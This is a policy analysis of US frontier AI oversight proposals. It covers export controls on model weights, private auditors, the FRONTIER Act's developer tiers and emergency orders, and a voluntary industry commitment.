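Export controls can cover unpublished weights that a company sends abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad with American chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before most of it was due to take effect.

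The rule exempted open-weight models. American export controls generally do not apply to technology or software that its owner has made public, so publishing a model's weights takes them outside those controls. The government could try to change this, but a ban on publication would face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a ban on a private sale. Such a ban also couldn't stop a company in China from publishing a model, and banning Americans from using that model would mostly stop people who obey the law.

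Controls on chips can reach foreign developers earlier, during training. They slow these developers down but don't let the United States block their releases. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export limits.

Export controls are most effective against closed models, where the need to block releases in advance is weakest. With open-weight models, a government can act only before publication, and only if it has power over the developer.

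### Private auditors and rules for companies

Several proposals aim to oversee dangerous models without requiring a licence for each one. Under Ball's plan, the largest laboratories would publish their safety frameworks, as state laws already require, and private auditors certified by the government would check whether the laboratories followed them. The government could require laboratories to pass an audit, or reward those that did by protecting them from some lawsuits or buying only their models.

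Ball prefers private bodies because they could pay more than the government, buy computing power quickly and invent new methods, such as continuous AI-assisted audits. Different bodies could specialise in cyberattacks, biology or the way laboratories use AI to build better AI. European governments might also trust them more than they would trust an American agency.

He accepts that auditors would at first mostly check laboratories against the laboratories' own rules. He argues that nobody else yet knows enough to write better ones, and that auditors would learn what good practice looks like by working inside the laboratories. That seems plausible, but it depends on auditors being willing to criticise the rules as well as a laboratory's failure to follow them.

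The plan also moves the focus from the model to the company. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan had argued that rules for frontier AI should mainly apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year, rather than to models above a computing threshold. In his later essay, Ball adds that a model's weights may one day change every hour and differ for every user, which would make it almost impossible to say what a licence covers.

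Rules for companies can also cover what happens before a release. A laboratory may use a dangerous model internally for months, and no model card will show how well the laboratory controls staff access to it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

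Rules based on spending could miss a dangerous model from a company that spends little. A small team could discover a much cheaper training method or make an open-weight model more dangerous. The rules would exempt a five-person company even if it were working on viruses.

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the most detailed of these designs in July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

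The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register the company |
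| Very large | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

The registration requirement is light. A large developer must file a statement and pay a fee to build or run a frontier model, but the statement covers only its names, offices, owners and contacts. The government would then publish a list of companies, but not a list of approved models.

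The bill would also close a gap in California's law by counting both the theft of a frontier model's weights and a loss of control as incidents, whether or not anyone was hurt. Anthropic's framework would count a loss of control only if it killed or injured someone.

The Commerce Secretary could stop a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. It would work like this:

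1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that the risk exists. Unless there is no time, the developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
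5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Until then, courts can hear only constitutional objections.

A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales, two and a half times the length of the Fable suspension, before a court looked at the evidence. But it would get reasons, a hearing and a time limit, none of which the Fable letter provided. The bill would also forbid every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the same grounds by other means.

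An order would apply to modified versions of a model as well as the original, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights would apparently be free to keep using them, so the blocking power would be mostly ineffective once the weights were public.

Some of the thresholds are also badly drawn. The two higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing would escape the outside audit. Ilya Sutskever and others founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Officials could raise the computing threshold without going back to Congress but could not lower it, even though falling training costs are a reason to lower it.

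Small developers would mostly be exempt. If OpenBase has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. But the bill counts the computing power used in a model's original training run as well as in later changes. The drafters probably did not intend this, but on a literal reading the five-person company might become a frontier developer if it retrained a much larger open-weight model, even though it had done almost none of the training.

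The bill would prevent states from imposing their own duties on AI developers of any size to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits for them or report related incidents. A company too small for the federal rules, such as one that trained a model with half the threshold amount, would then have no such duties under state or federal law. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

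The bill's prospects are poor. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There has been no sign of a vote on the bill since. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

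### Voluntary promises

The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. It also helped to defeat a Republican's frontier AI bill in Utah, which died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough authority to prevent unintended hacking. Outsiders will assess these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board will review progress.

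Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start.

There are good reasons to doubt it will be enough. The companies that made promises to the White House in 2023 had published evidence for only about half of what researchers looked for. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack. A board committee that heard those concerns might have helped, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to act.

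OpenAI has favoured voluntary cooperation. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that developers share knowledge and access with the federal government and get relief from state AI bills in return. The proposal would not have given the government a power to block releases. Ball says that by June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all shown some support for private bodies that verify what laboratories do.

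| Design | What developers publish | Who checks | Who can block a release | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Safety framework, test results and a risk report every six months | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Exempt |
| Ball's private auditors | Safety framework | Private bodies that the government certifies | Nobody, unless the law makes a certificate compulsory | Exempt |
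| FRONTIER Act | A report on each model; large developers add a safety framework and audit results | Outside auditors, with a licence for those that assess the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Exempt unless they train a frontier model |
| Joint Commitment | No fixed set of documents | Outside assessors and a board committee | Only the company | Not involved |

### A licence for the auditor

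The FRONTIER Act and Ball's plan license auditors instead of models. Anthropic's framework allows this too. Gillian Hadfield, who helped design the registries described earlier, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have long proposed such a system, which they call "regulatory markets".

Licensing auditors instead of models gives the government far fewer decisions to make. If five developers each released ten new versions a year, an authority that licensed models would have to make fifty decisions, while one that licensed auditors might have half a dozen auditors to supervise. Developers wouldn't have to wait for an official before each release, and nobody would need the government's permission to publish a model, which avoids part of the First Amendment problem.

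But the auditor then has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is the FRONTIER Act's test of whether a very large developer's safety measures are good enough. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to society but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the auditor puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 10%, the loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably, so two honest auditors could easily disagree, and a developer would want to hire the more optimistic one. Anthropic suggests that the government rate the auditors and assign the best ones to developers at random.

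To discourage leniency, the bill relies on the threat that an auditor will lose its licence if a model it approved turns out not to have been safe enough, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That would probably make auditors list every weakness they can think of. The bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so government supervision would have to provide most of the deterrence that liability provides elsewhere.

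Whoever licenses the auditors also has considerable power over the whole system. Under the bill, the requirement for the largest developers to use a licensed auditor starts one year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client. An administration that disliked the requirement could license nobody, and it would never take effect. In the compulsory version of Ball's plan, licensing nobody would instead prevent laboratories from getting the certificate they need to operate.

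Withdrawing a certificate that covers a whole company would affect every product the company sells, including those that hospitals and banks depend on, so a government might hesitate to do it over one dangerous model. An order against a single model is easier to use. The FRONTIER Act includes both, and it requires an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

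For open-weight models, the referral has to come before publication. Under the bill, releasing a model's weights counts as a change that can require a new risk report, but the developer may publish the report and the weights at the same time. The largest developers' auditors might report a danger earlier, but smaller frontier developers would have no such auditor, so the Secretary might first learn of the danger when the weights were already online. Requiring developers to file the report a few weeks before publishing weights would solve much of this problem without imposing a licence on any other release.
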